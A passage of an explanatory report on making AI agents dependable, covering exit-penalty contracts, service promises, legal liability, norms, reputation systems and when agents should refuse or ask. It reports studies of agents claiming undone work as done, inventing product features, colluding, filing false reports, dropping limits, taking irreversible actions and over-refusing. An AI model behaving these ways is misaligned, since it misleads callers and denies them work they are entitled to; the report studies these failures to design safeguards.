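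These methods suit language models fairly well, because ordinary code can work out which messages are currently allowed and leave the model to choose among them. *Kiko* (2026) offers a way to program agents from BSPL protocols. *G2CP* (2026) gives language-model agents a formal language with commitments, in which they exchange operations on a graph (a network of linked items) instead of free text. Its tests covered 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 from industry. All the agents in its design coordinate through this language, but a shop can't assume that a courier it has never dealt with uses it. According to *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), the field still needs standards, methods for specifying what messages mean, and a way to run these systems at very large scale.

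### Paying to leave

A commitment that nobody may ever leave can be wasteful. Suppose a courier has committed to a delivery for a shop that will earn it $40, then finds another job that would earn it $75 in the same hours. If it switched, the courier would gain $35 and the shop would lose $30 finding a replacement, so the two together would be $5 better off.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed contracts that either party may leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. The table shows what happens in the courier's case, with the shop's position measured against a completed delivery.

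| Penalty | What the courier does | Courier gets | Shop gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Leaves | $65 | −$20 | $45 |
| $30 | Leaves | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| $36 | Stays | $40 | $0 | $40 |

With a penalty of $30, the courier can take the better job and the shop loses nothing, because the penalty covers its loss. Any penalty above $35 makes the courier stay, and the two together miss a $5 gain. A $10 penalty produces the same combined total as the $30 one, but it would also let the courier leave for a rival job worth $60, which would gain the courier $20 before the penalty and lose the shop $30. If the penalty equals the caller's loss, a courier that considers only its own income leaves exactly when leaving raises the combined total.

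That result assumes the courier ignores the chance that the shop will leave first. If the shop leaves, it pays the penalty, and the courier is free to take the rival job anyway. Suppose both penalties are $30, the rival job won't disappear, and the courier thinks the shop has an 8% chance of leaving:

```
Leave now:  75 − 30                      = 45.0
Wait:       0.08 × (75 + 30) + 0.92 × 40 = 45.2
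```

The courier waits and usually ends up keeping the contract, even though leaving would have raised the combined total by $5 at no cost to the shop. Sandholm and Lesser proved that the option to leave can help both parties despite this reluctance. In one of their examples, adapted here to a shop and a courier, each expects one other offer for the same job. The shop's offer is equally likely to be any price from $0 to $100, and the courier's any price from $0 to $110. If both waited for these offers, the shop would pay $50 on average and the courier would earn $55, so no binding price can satisfy both.

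A shop and a courier can agree on a price of $52.50 if the shop can leave by paying the courier $30 and the courier can leave by paying the shop $20. A courier that ignored the chance of the shop leaving would leave for any offer above $72.50, while one that takes it into account waits for an offer of about $87. Even so, the shop's expected cost falls to about $45.80 and the courier's expected income rises to about $61.70, because each can take an unusually good offer and compensate the other.

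A contract could instead list the events that excuse each party, such as a van breaking down. Sandholm and Lesser saw three difficulties with this. Nobody can foresee every relevant event, the list grows very quickly when combinations of events matter, and sometimes only one party can see whether an event happened, and that party has a reason to lie about it. With an exit penalty, the courier doesn't have to prove that its van broke down, because it pays the same amount whatever its reason.

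The penalty can also rise with time. A courier that withdraws at eight leaves the shop four hours to find another courier, so it might pay $5 then and $30 at half past eleven. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* compared several ways of choosing and raising penalties, and found that low but nonzero penalties worked best in every setting.

### Promises about rates

A receiver that runs on a language model will sometimes fail however hard its owner tries, so the owner may prefer to promise a success rate. A service-level agreement for a courier's agent, for example, might promise that at least 95% of the address changes the agent accepts each month will be correct in the delivery record within two hours. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, ask whether agents can work together under reliability expectations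 like those for ordinary web services.

A small caller can't check such a promise reliably. Suppose a shop sends 20 accepted requests a month, so two failures break the promise. If failures are independent, an agent that is right exactly 95% of the time will break it by chance in 26% of months, while an agent that is right only 90% of the time will keep it in 39% of months. With 1,000 requests a month, the 90% agent would almost always break the promise and a 97% agent would almost always keep it. An agent at exactly 95% would still break it in nearly half of all months, so an owner should promise somewhat less than it expects to deliver. Real failures also tend to cluster, for example after a model update, so a month's results are less informative than they would be if failures were independent.

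If the 95% target counts only the requests a courier accepts, the courier could meet it by turning down every difficult one. The agreement should therefore also set a minimum acceptance rate, such as 90% of the changes that arrive before the van is loaded. The shop needs the loading times to check this rate.

Compensation for a missed rate also differs from an exit penalty, because service-level agreements usually give the customer a discount on later bills. A discount of a few dollars won't repair the harm from a passport sent to an old address. For requests like that, the shop needs a commitment about the individual change.

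### Who owes the money when an agent accepts?

A commitment in Singh's sense isn't automatically a legal contract, and the program that sends the acceptance has no money for a court to award. The debtor is normally the person or company that uses the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form a contract between their users even if no person reviewed the terms.

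A company can't easily disown what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay. A courier would have similar trouble arguing that only its agent had promised the address change, although the Air Canada case concerned misleading information rather than a broken contract.

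Contracts that an agent makes by mistake are harder to deal with. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), programs had traded cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, and upheld the trades. That approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of a language-model agent can't foresee its individual decisions in the same way. It is therefore less clear whose knowledge would count if the agent accepted an absurd price.

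Singh mentions engineers who worry that modelling a message as a commitment will create a legal liability. An offer to sell a camera binds the seller equally whether or not the software stores it as a commitment, and an unclear offer mostly gives the parties more to argue about. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A hides the receiver's plans and tools from the caller, which makes it harder to assign liability when something goes wrong. A shop and a courier can avoid much of this uncertainty by signing an ordinary written contract before their agents exchange messages. The contract should name the two companies, say which messages count as acceptance, limit what each agent may agree to, and set the penalties.

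### What if the penalty has nothing to act on?

All of this assumes that the shop can detect a breach, knows whom to charge, and is dealing with someone who will change their behaviour to avoid paying.

An exit penalty works well when the courier announces that it is leaving. A courier that says "Done" and does nothing avoids the penalty unless the shop notices. If the shop notices a quarter of such failures, a $30 penalty costs a dishonest courier only $7.50 on average. The penalty for a hidden failure would have to exceed $120 to make the $30 honest exit cheaper. If a postcondition check raises the detection rate to 90%, a penalty above about $33 is enough.

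Checking more often is better than raising the penalty, because high penalties also make honest receivers decline. Suppose the courier earns $5 for each change it completes and pays a penalty for each one it accepts but fails to complete. With a $30 penalty, it breaks even when it succeeds 86% of the time (30/35). Its agent has reason to turn down the riskiest requests immediately, while the shop still has time to make other arrangements. With a $120 penalty, the courier has to succeed 96% of the time to break even (120/125), so one that succeeds 95% of the time would refuse every change.

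If the shop doesn't know who owns the agent, or the owner has no money, the shop can ask for a deposit. An escrow company or a smart contract can hold it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a smart contract as a self-executing agreement that can hold and transfer value. But a smart contract can't access a courier's delivery record, so someone has to report whether the address changed. If the report is wrong, nobody can reverse the payment. Whoever holds the private key also controls the funds, so an attacker who manipulates an agent holding the key could take the whole deposit. An escrow company is slower, but it can correct a mistake.

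The sharing bonus that Yadav and colleagues tested affected some models much more than others, so it is uncertain how much the model itself responds to money. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues that reports that some agents break promises when they benefit from doing so.

Agents break many promises without any motive for doing so. Tang and colleagues studied promises that an agent cannot keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, by promising the impossible or claiming to have already done what was asked. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. Every model also failed to act on some promises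 it could have kept, for example by promising a reminder without calling the tool to schedule it.

A penalty can't deter a model from breaking a promise that it doesn't know is empty or has forgotten. But it can influence the owner, who pays it and controls the agent's setup. Tang and colleagues found that telling the small models when they would run again cut their failures nearly in half in cases where they couldn't do what the user asked. A program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite suspect ones removed more. An owner could also pay for the ledger that Wei and colleagues tested. In the meantime, a caller can ask for evidence that something now exists to carry out the promise, such as a reservation number or a scheduled task's ID, and look it up before relying on the promise.

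## How can norms, reputation and testing make receiving agents more dependable?

A commitment binds one receiver to one caller for one job. A shop that deals with dozens of couriers also needs to know how they will treat requests that no contract mentions, and which courier to approach. Norms, tests and reputations can help because they work across many interactions. A norm is a rule of conduct for a group of agents, backed by prevention, sanctions or expectation. Tests and reputations give a caller evidence about a receiver. Owners who depend on a good reputation also have a reason to keep their agents reliable.

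### Social laws fixed in advance

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies rules that designers choose before any agent starts work. Its main example is a group of mobile robots on a square grid. Each robot has its own programmer and destinations, so without rules the robots would collide or have to negotiate constantly.

One law makes every robot move constantly along a single winding loop that passes through every square. The robots never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot may need 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it. A better law, for robots that can sense each other one square away, lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the floor and gives priority to the robot that reaches a junction first. Robots can then plan their own routes and stay close to the shortest ones, as long as there aren't too many robots for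 the size of the grid.

In the general model, an agent predicts the result of an action from the current state, the action and the law in force. A stricter law can rule out possible results but never adds any. If every courier obeys a law to answer within two minutes, a shop no longer has to plan for an answer after an hour. But a stricter law also forbids actions that agents may need for their own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large systems.

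The theory assumes that every programmer obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that agents with different designers may find some laws irrational to follow. For example, a courier that loses money on every late address change has little reason to obey a law that requires it to accept such changes.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

An electronic institution is a platform that agents must act through, with rules about who may send which message and when. *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, by Criado, Argente and colleagues, describes one such platform, AMELI, in which programs called governors let through only the actions that the rules permit. This approach, called regimentation, makes violations impossible. The alternative, called enforcement, is to detect violations and respond to them, for example with fines.

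A2A already regiments one rule by returning an error to any caller that sends a message to a finished task. Many other rules can't be regimented. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning library books within two weeks. A library can fine readers who return books late, but it can't prevent them from doing so.

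Regimentation makes agents more predictable but less flexible, because it also blocks violations that would have done some good. Grossi and colleagues describe a compromise, in which the system lets an action go ahead, checks a condition later and undoes the action if the condition fails. For instance, a courier's database could treat each address change as provisional for ten minutes and reverse it if the delivery instructions had changed too.

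Sanctions can also be too harsh. If a platform expels a courier after one late answer, a courier that has already answered late has no reason to follow the other rules.

Enforcement depends on someone noticing the violation. Criado and colleagues studied mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish rules. Buyers and sellers must register each transfer within fifteen days, but they have to start the registration themselves. If they don't, the seller may go on using water that now belongs to the buyer, and the platform can't detect it because the pumping happens outside the software. The researchers added a grievance procedure that lets other water users file a complaint if they notice a violation. A courier platform would need one too, since it can't check whether a parcel reached the right door.

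### Three norms for receivers

Here are three norms that a platform for couriers might adopt.

| Norm | How to check it | Prevention or sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver accepts, refuses or asks a question within two minutes of a request | The platform compares the times of the request and the reply | The platform records a refusal at the deadline and blocks any later acceptance; repeated silence lowers the courier's rating |
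| Every refusal has a reason code from an agreed list, which includes "reason withheld" | Software checks that a code is there; an auditor compares a sample of codes with tracking data | The platform returns refusals that have no code; false codes lead to a fine |
| The receiver announces any change to the task and waits for approval before acting | The caller compares the approved request with the courier's records from before and after | A filter on the database blocks changes to fields that the request doesn't mention; other unannounced changes lead to a fine |

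A courier could satisfy the deadline rule by asking a pointless question just before the two minutes are up, so the platform should also track how often each courier's questions lead to a completed job.

The rule about changes is the most valuable of the three because it covers what A2A's task states leave out. The check works even when an agent has misread a request and so announces no change, because it compares records instead of relying on the agent's understanding. Fining honest misreadings, though it may seem harsh, gives the owner a reason to have the agent confirm ambiguous requests.

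### Advertised skills as a market for lemons

Norms apply to agents already on the platform, but a caller also has to choose among them. An A2A Agent Card lists an agent's skills without any evidence that the agent has them. Mittal compares this with the used-car market, which the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one, a "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw from the market, which lowers the average further.

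Suppose half of all courier agents get 92% of address changes right and the other half get 55% right, but all of them advertise the same skill. A shop that picks at random can expect 73.5% of its changes to be right, and will pay only what that average is worth. The better agents cost more to run but earn no more, so their owners have no reason to keep paying for quality.

Mittal lists seven ways an agent can fail a caller. A crash or a timeout is obvious. A refusal is "honest and useful", because the caller can immediately try something else, and a partial result does little harm if the agent labels it as partial. Misrouting sends a task to an agent whose advertised skill doesn't match what the caller needs. Drift occurs when an agent's reliability changes, usually after a model update, but its advertisement stays the same. The confident wrong answer is the hardest failure to handle, because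 it looks just like a right one until someone checks it.

Ratings should treat a refusal differently from a wrong answer. An agent that can do 70 of 100 jobs and refuses the other 30 scores 70% if the platform counts refusals as failures. If it instead guesses at those 30 and gets five right, it scores 75%, even though it has given 25 callers a wrong answer.

To separate good agents from bad ones, Mittal proposes a layer of software above A2A. In this layer, a descriptor replaces the bare claim of a skill with an estimate of the agent's performance and the evidence for it. For example, it might state a success rate of 0.91 on a named benchmark, lower accuracy on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens, the model version, and an expiry date in thirty days. Callers can send test tasks whose answers they already know. An independent party can test the agent and sign the result, which is called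 an attestation. The outcomes of real tasks feed a shared record of the agent's reputation.

These measures work if lying about a skill costs more than it earns. Let g be the extra income an unreliable agent gets by passing as a reliable one, and c the extra cost of keeping up the pretence through tests and later discovery. The agent does better by being honest if:

```
c > g
```

Suppose an agent known to be unreliable earns $1,000 a month and one believed to be reliable earns $1,400, so g is $400. If faking reliability costs $300 a month, the unreliable agent nets $1,100, so faking is worthwhile. If it costs $500, the agent nets only $900, less than it would earn without faking. Passing the tests must also cost a reliable agent less than $400 a month. If it costs $450, the agent's owner won't bother, and callers won't be able to tell which agents are reliable.

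Mittal's argument is theoretical and includes no new measurements of real agents. A small simulation used the success rates of 92% and 55% from the example above. Without the extra layer, callers soon got only 55% of their jobs done correctly. With the layer, and with the cost of faking set at one and a half times the gain, they got close to 92%. No language model took part, and Mittal chose all the rates, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The condition is sound, but a shop would have to estimate c and g for its own market.

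### How much can test tasks prove?

A shop that sends 30 test requests and gets 30 correct results might think it has found a very reliable agent. But an agent with a failure rate f passes all 30 with probability (1 − f)³⁰, and this is still 5% when f is 9.5%:

```
(1 − f)^30 = 0.05   →   f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095
```

At 95% confidence, 30 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300. That is a lot of testing for one small shop, so Mittal wants many callers to share an attestation.

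The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the receiver treats them the same way. An owner who recognises the tests could send them to a better model or have a person check the answers. Thirty clean tests would then be no evidence of how the receiver handles ordinary requests. A shop can make its tests harder to spot by sending real parcels to its own staff and changing their addresses. It can also check the results of genuine requests, since the courier can't tell which ones will be checked. Careful callers already check postconditions on genuine requests, and those checks also serve as tests.

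Anyone who relies on an attestation must also trust whoever signed it. Mittal proposes that testers publish a transcript that others can reproduce, so that anyone who invents results risks exposure. Testers could also post a bond that they lose if an audit finds inflated scores. But a tester could still help a client by choosing easy tasks, and Mittal concedes that collusion benefits both in the short run.

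A model update can invalidate all of this evidence at once. Mittal proposes that earlier evidence expire whenever the version changes, but this works only if the owner announces the change. A shop that relies on its own results will often notice too late. Suppose an unannounced update raises an agent's failure rate from 5% to 15%, and the shop investigates whenever it finds four or more failures in 30 jobs. Over the next 30 jobs, it would have about a one-in-three chance of missing the change. If nothing had changed, it would still investigate 6% of batches. A norm that requires owners to announce updates would help more than extra tests.

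### When does reputation deter cheating?

An agent with a bad reputation loses future business, so the effect of reputation depends on how much the agent's owner values future income. Economists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the value today of one unit of income in the next round. The factor also accounts for the chance that there will be no next round.

Suppose a courier can gain 10 once by reporting a difficult job as done, and will then lose 2 in every later round because shops trust it less. Cheating doesn't pay if the later losses are worth at least as much as the gain:

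```
2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + ... = 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 10   →   δ ≥ 10/12 = 5/6
```

If δ is the chance that the business relationship continues for another round, 5/6 corresponds to an average of five more rounds. A shop that orders once a year from a courier it may soon replace can't expect that many. If shops discover only half of such cheats, the expected loss per round falls to 1, and δ has to be at least 10/11, which corresponds to an average of ten more rounds.

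A courier that can start again under a new name doesn't lose even that. To deter it, building up a new identity must cost more than the gain of 10. Platforms can raise that cost with a deposit or a trial period, but these also burden honest newcomers.

### Cheap identities and paid praise

New identities and reviews are currently very cheap on open registries. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers), has been running on Ethereum since January 2026 and lets agents leave feedback about one another. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements on three blockchains, where more than 98% of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for a feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0042 on BNB Chain, so a thousand fake reviews would cost about $55 on the first and $4 on the second.

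*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most identities in the registry were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and that manipulation through multiple identities was widespread on all three blockchains it examined. It recommends grouping reviewers whose money comes from the same source, limiting how much each group can affect a score, and using medians so that one extreme rating can't dominate.

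*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified person or company, so that others can see when many agents have the same owner. This would expose a courier that reviews itself under fifty names, but not five real companies that agree to give each other good reviews.

Ratings based on payments are harder to fake because faking them costs money, although a payment doesn't prove that the work was good. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million payments made to agents on 16 blockchains over 157 days, averaging about nine cents each. Its method rates a provider by the paths of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts, so fake customers with no such connection add little, however much they pay. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was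 about 23 times harder than under a standard method that looks for buyers with similar habits.

A caller can also give priority to its own experience. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which reports from other agents can adjust a caller's opinion of a receiver but can't outweigh the caller's own observations. This protects a shop that has already used a courier, but a shop looking for its first courier has only the reports, so it should start with low-value parcels.

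### Do language-model agents respond to rules and sanctions?

Written rules alone often fail when agents gain by breaking them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put pairs of agents in charge of competing firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to sell. They tested three versions, with 90 runs of each. Without rules or sanctions, the agents often divided the markets between them, and half of the runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written ban to their instructions brought no reliable improvement. In the third version, software monitored the public market results and applied sanctions from a published list. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, a difference from the other versions far too large to be chance.

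By contrast, explicit rules for cooperating raised output in the simulated company that Yadav and colleagues studied, but the agents there gave up nothing by following them. Instruction alone can probably establish a rule such as "announce any change to the task" more easily than one that costs the courier money.

A sanction may protect callers without changing how the agent behaves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four older models write product listings for competing merchants. Despite an instruction to be honest, 63% to 80% of listings under competitive pressure contained invented features. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken, so the researchers based the penalty on those:

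```
penalty = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)
```

D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its reputation from 0 to 1, and c is the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ exempts the level of complaints that even honest sellers get. It was about 7.5% here, so a seller with 5% complaints was not penalized, and one with 20% was penalized only for the 12.5 points above the threshold. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because the researchers assumed that customers question their claims less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty with no threshold.

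The penalty drew customers away from dishonest merchants, but on its own it hardly changed what the agents wrote. The agents invented far fewer features when each fall in their score also triggered a short note with an instruction to reconsider whatever might have caused it. With a memory of earlier notes, the note and the penalty together cut the share of invented features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 for the other two. Explaining the penalty in the instructions every round was much less effective, and about half of the added features were still invented. The note has to reach the agent's context, which its owner controls, so a courier platform can send such notes but can't make a courier's agent read them.

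*CoopEval*, a comparison by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also found that reputation was a weak incentive. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, played four games in which each player gains at the others' expense by not cooperating. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and scored the results from 0% (nobody cooperates) to 100% (everybody does).

| Arrangement | Average score |
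|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% |
| New partners each round, who can see a player's record and its past partners' records | 23% |
| New partners each round, who can see a player's record | 32% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In theory, the models had enough incentive to protect their reputations. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that cheats gains one point now and can lose one point in every later round, so a 1/2 chance of another round is enough to deter cheating. The actual chance was 0.8. But the models were less willing to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record. If good conduct doesn't earn better treatment, an agent has little reason to protect its record. This result favours a long relationship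 with one courier, or a contract, over reliance on public ratings.

### Who should report and punish?

Some systems leave sanctions to the agents, but models don't always use them sensibly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave seven agents 20 tokens each per round to keep or put into a shared fund. Agents could join a group whose members could pay one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average but almost never punished anyone. It gave 0.06 punishments for every reward, while people in a similar experiment gave 1.66. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed at most a quarter of its tokens 69% of the time. In a similar game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some models punished the agents that had contributed most, which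 removes the benefit of punishment.

Agents can also misuse a complaints system. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a social media market, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each simulation ran on a model they had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. At first, any report of a violation removed the accused agent. In the social media and chatbot markets, the badly trained agents filed false reports against rivals, and the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishery, the badly trained agents reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

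Having a small language model check each report helped in every setting. Removing agents whose reports failed the check was riskier, because it also punished honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random. The most consistent system gave each reporter a reliability score and took more off it for each new false report:

```
score = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + ... + f))
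```

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check, f the number that failed, and k the weight of a failure. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. If k is 3, an agent with five valid and five false reports has a score of 7/53, or 0.13. If every report counted equally, its score would be 7/13, or 0.54, and it could mix true and false reports indefinitely. Reports from agents with low scores no longer trigger a check on their own. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

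A courier platform could score shops in the same way, since a shop seeking a refund might falsely complain that a courier broke the rule on announcing changes. An occasional mistaken complaint would only slightly reduce the shop's influence over the courier's rating, but repeated false complaints would soon leave it with almost none.

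## When is it worth letting the receiver use its own judgment?

Letting the receiver use its own judgment is worth the added unpredictability when many requests contain gaps or mistakes that nobody could have written a rule for. When rules are enough, a web service is better, since it can already refuse a caller without permission or a request with a missing value. An agent can also stop a request that breaks no written rule, ask what an unclear request means, or find another way to reach the caller's goal. Current agents do these things only some of the time, so the choice depends on how often a task calls for them.

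### Stopping a bad request

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, with one detail changed within each pair. The agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask in the other, for example because a document's label and the official register give different years for the approved version. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

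The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% of the time when they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at holding back than at acting. Models released since then may do better, but skill at completing tasks didn't predict restraint in these tests. The models were also no more careful when a task would change data.

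Many agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold that much. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it stopped without clearly refusing or asking, which leaves the caller little to act on.

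A refusal helps only if the caller acts on it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that refused questions it couldn't answer. For three models that used the tool, the refusals cut wrong answers to those questions from 64.5% to 10.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the refusals and gave up on only 3.2% of the questions, up from 1.4%. A caller that runs on a language model should therefore handle refusals in ordinary code.

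Agents that obey every peer are easier to misuse, because anyone who can message them can exploit their permissions. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. A courier's agent that never made such checks would accept "the customer has confirmed the new address" from any caller. Access to tools can also weaken refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that work with both images and text failed to refuse harmful requests an average of 5.7 percentage points more often when they had tools.

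### Refusing too much

Bad requests are usually rare, so even a low rate of wrongful refusals can outweigh the benefit of catching them. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, h the share of those that the receiver stops, and w the share of good requests that it wrongly refuses. If a bad request that gets through costs H and a wrongful refusal costs W, the freedom to refuse pays when:

```
b · h · H > (1 − b) · w · W
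```

An agent can wrongly refuse more requests after a run of justified refusals. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests that gave models ordinary tasks with examples of earlier refusals in their context. Llama-3.3-70B wrongly refused 0.6% of the tasks with no examples and 12.8% with 20. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below 1% throughout.

Suppose 1% of address changes are fraudulent and a courier's agent stops 59% of those, roughly the average in the tests by Liu and colleagues. If the agent wrongly refuses 0.6% of honest requests, its refusals do more good than harm as long as a fraud is at least about as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If that rate rises to 12.8% after the agent has turned away 20 thieves, a fraud would have to be about 21 times as harmful. The agent could then do more harm than good until its owner clears its context.

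### Asking instead of guessing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and ran the tasks with every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools). Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with full instructions and 12.5% of the time when the goal was missing.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's success rate under full instructions. This raised the estimated success rate on tasks with a missing goal to 36.6%. Most of the remaining loss came from runs in which the agent never asked. Agents asked a question in about one run in ten with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% of runs with the fourth, so the owner's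 choice of harness matters as well as the model.

Asking questions did little to help agents when the instructions left out what they were not allowed to do. They finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke a rule every time, so their success rate was zero. Answers to their questions would have raised it only to 3.2%. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to ask about it, so a caller should state its rules in the request and let the agent ask about the rest.

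*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could question a simulated user with agents that had to guess. On operating-system and database tasks with missing or faulty values, asking raised success for all seven models, by 11.5 to 23.6 points. Asking lowered success on tasks that used web APIs, by 25 points when the request was ambiguously worded. Some agents stopped following the strict format the API required once they could also write questions. Others gave up and reported a problem after a technical error they might have solved alone.

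Telling an agent what went wrong helps more than just letting it try again. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed computer tasks up to five times. GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5% with plain retries, and to 73.0% when a simulated user also explained how the result differed from what was wanted. For Kimi, the same three rates were 50.8%, 62.3% and 72.7%. The simulated user could see how the grading program had judged each attempt, so real callers should expect smaller gains.

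Agents often ask poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) classified 609 questions from agents that operate computers. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Asking more questions doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent that had to ask up to ten questions about a database query asked on average 4.8 about real ambiguities, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. In *Clarify Before Executing* (2026), 41.7% of the failures on ambiguous tasks were agents that got stuck, often because they kept asking questions instead of starting work.

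Agents may ask fewer clarifying questions when a request comes through another agent. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-4o asked about ambiguous requests when it worked alone but never did so inside a chain of agents that booked travel or placed trades. The test was small, with three runs per scenario, and it used an old model that was not told to ask. A separate program can ask the questions instead. In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to read each message between agents and ask a short question if something was missing or unclear. Adding this model raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points and increased time and cost by less than 10%.

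### Changing the plan

There is less evidence about receivers that depart from an instruction in order to reach its goal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* shows how sticking to the instruction can do harm. A chain of trading agents had to protect a user's capital first and follow the user's strategy second. The strategy, such as never selling under any circumstances, was wrong from the start, and later news contradicted it. The agents changed course early in only one of 12 runs. In the other runs they held on too long, and in some they never sold at all.

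Changing the plan without permission is also risky. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often dropped or loosened limits, such as a price ceiling or an approval step, when they passed work on. A receiver can avoid both problems by announcing a change and waiting for approval before making it.

### Long chains and the "zone of indifference"

The argument for judgment at every step is strongest for long chains of delegation. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) start from the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without critical thought or moral scrutiny. They argue that safety training and system instructions set this zone in current AI systems, and that a model complies with anything that doesn't cross a hard limit. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, a slight misunderstanding can pass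 through the whole chain because each agent acts as "an unthinking router". They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent notices when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and challenges the sender or asks a person.

The term comes from Chester Barnard, whose 1938 book on management described orders that subordinates follow without consciously questioning them. The DeepMind paper cites later writers instead of Barnard, but its definition is close to his. The comparison with AI is looser because Barnard's zone depended on people's willingness to accept authority, and managers could widen it with incentives, whereas developers largely set a model's zone in training. The edge of a model's zone is also less sharp than the paper suggests, since Larsen found that models sometimes answer and sometimes refuse the same harmful request.

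Barnard's later views fit the paper's conclusion better than his 1938 theory does. According to *Barnard's Regret*, he came to believe nearly two decades later that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority. In *Chester Barnard revisited*, Walsh and Brady find the same shift in his later work and letters.

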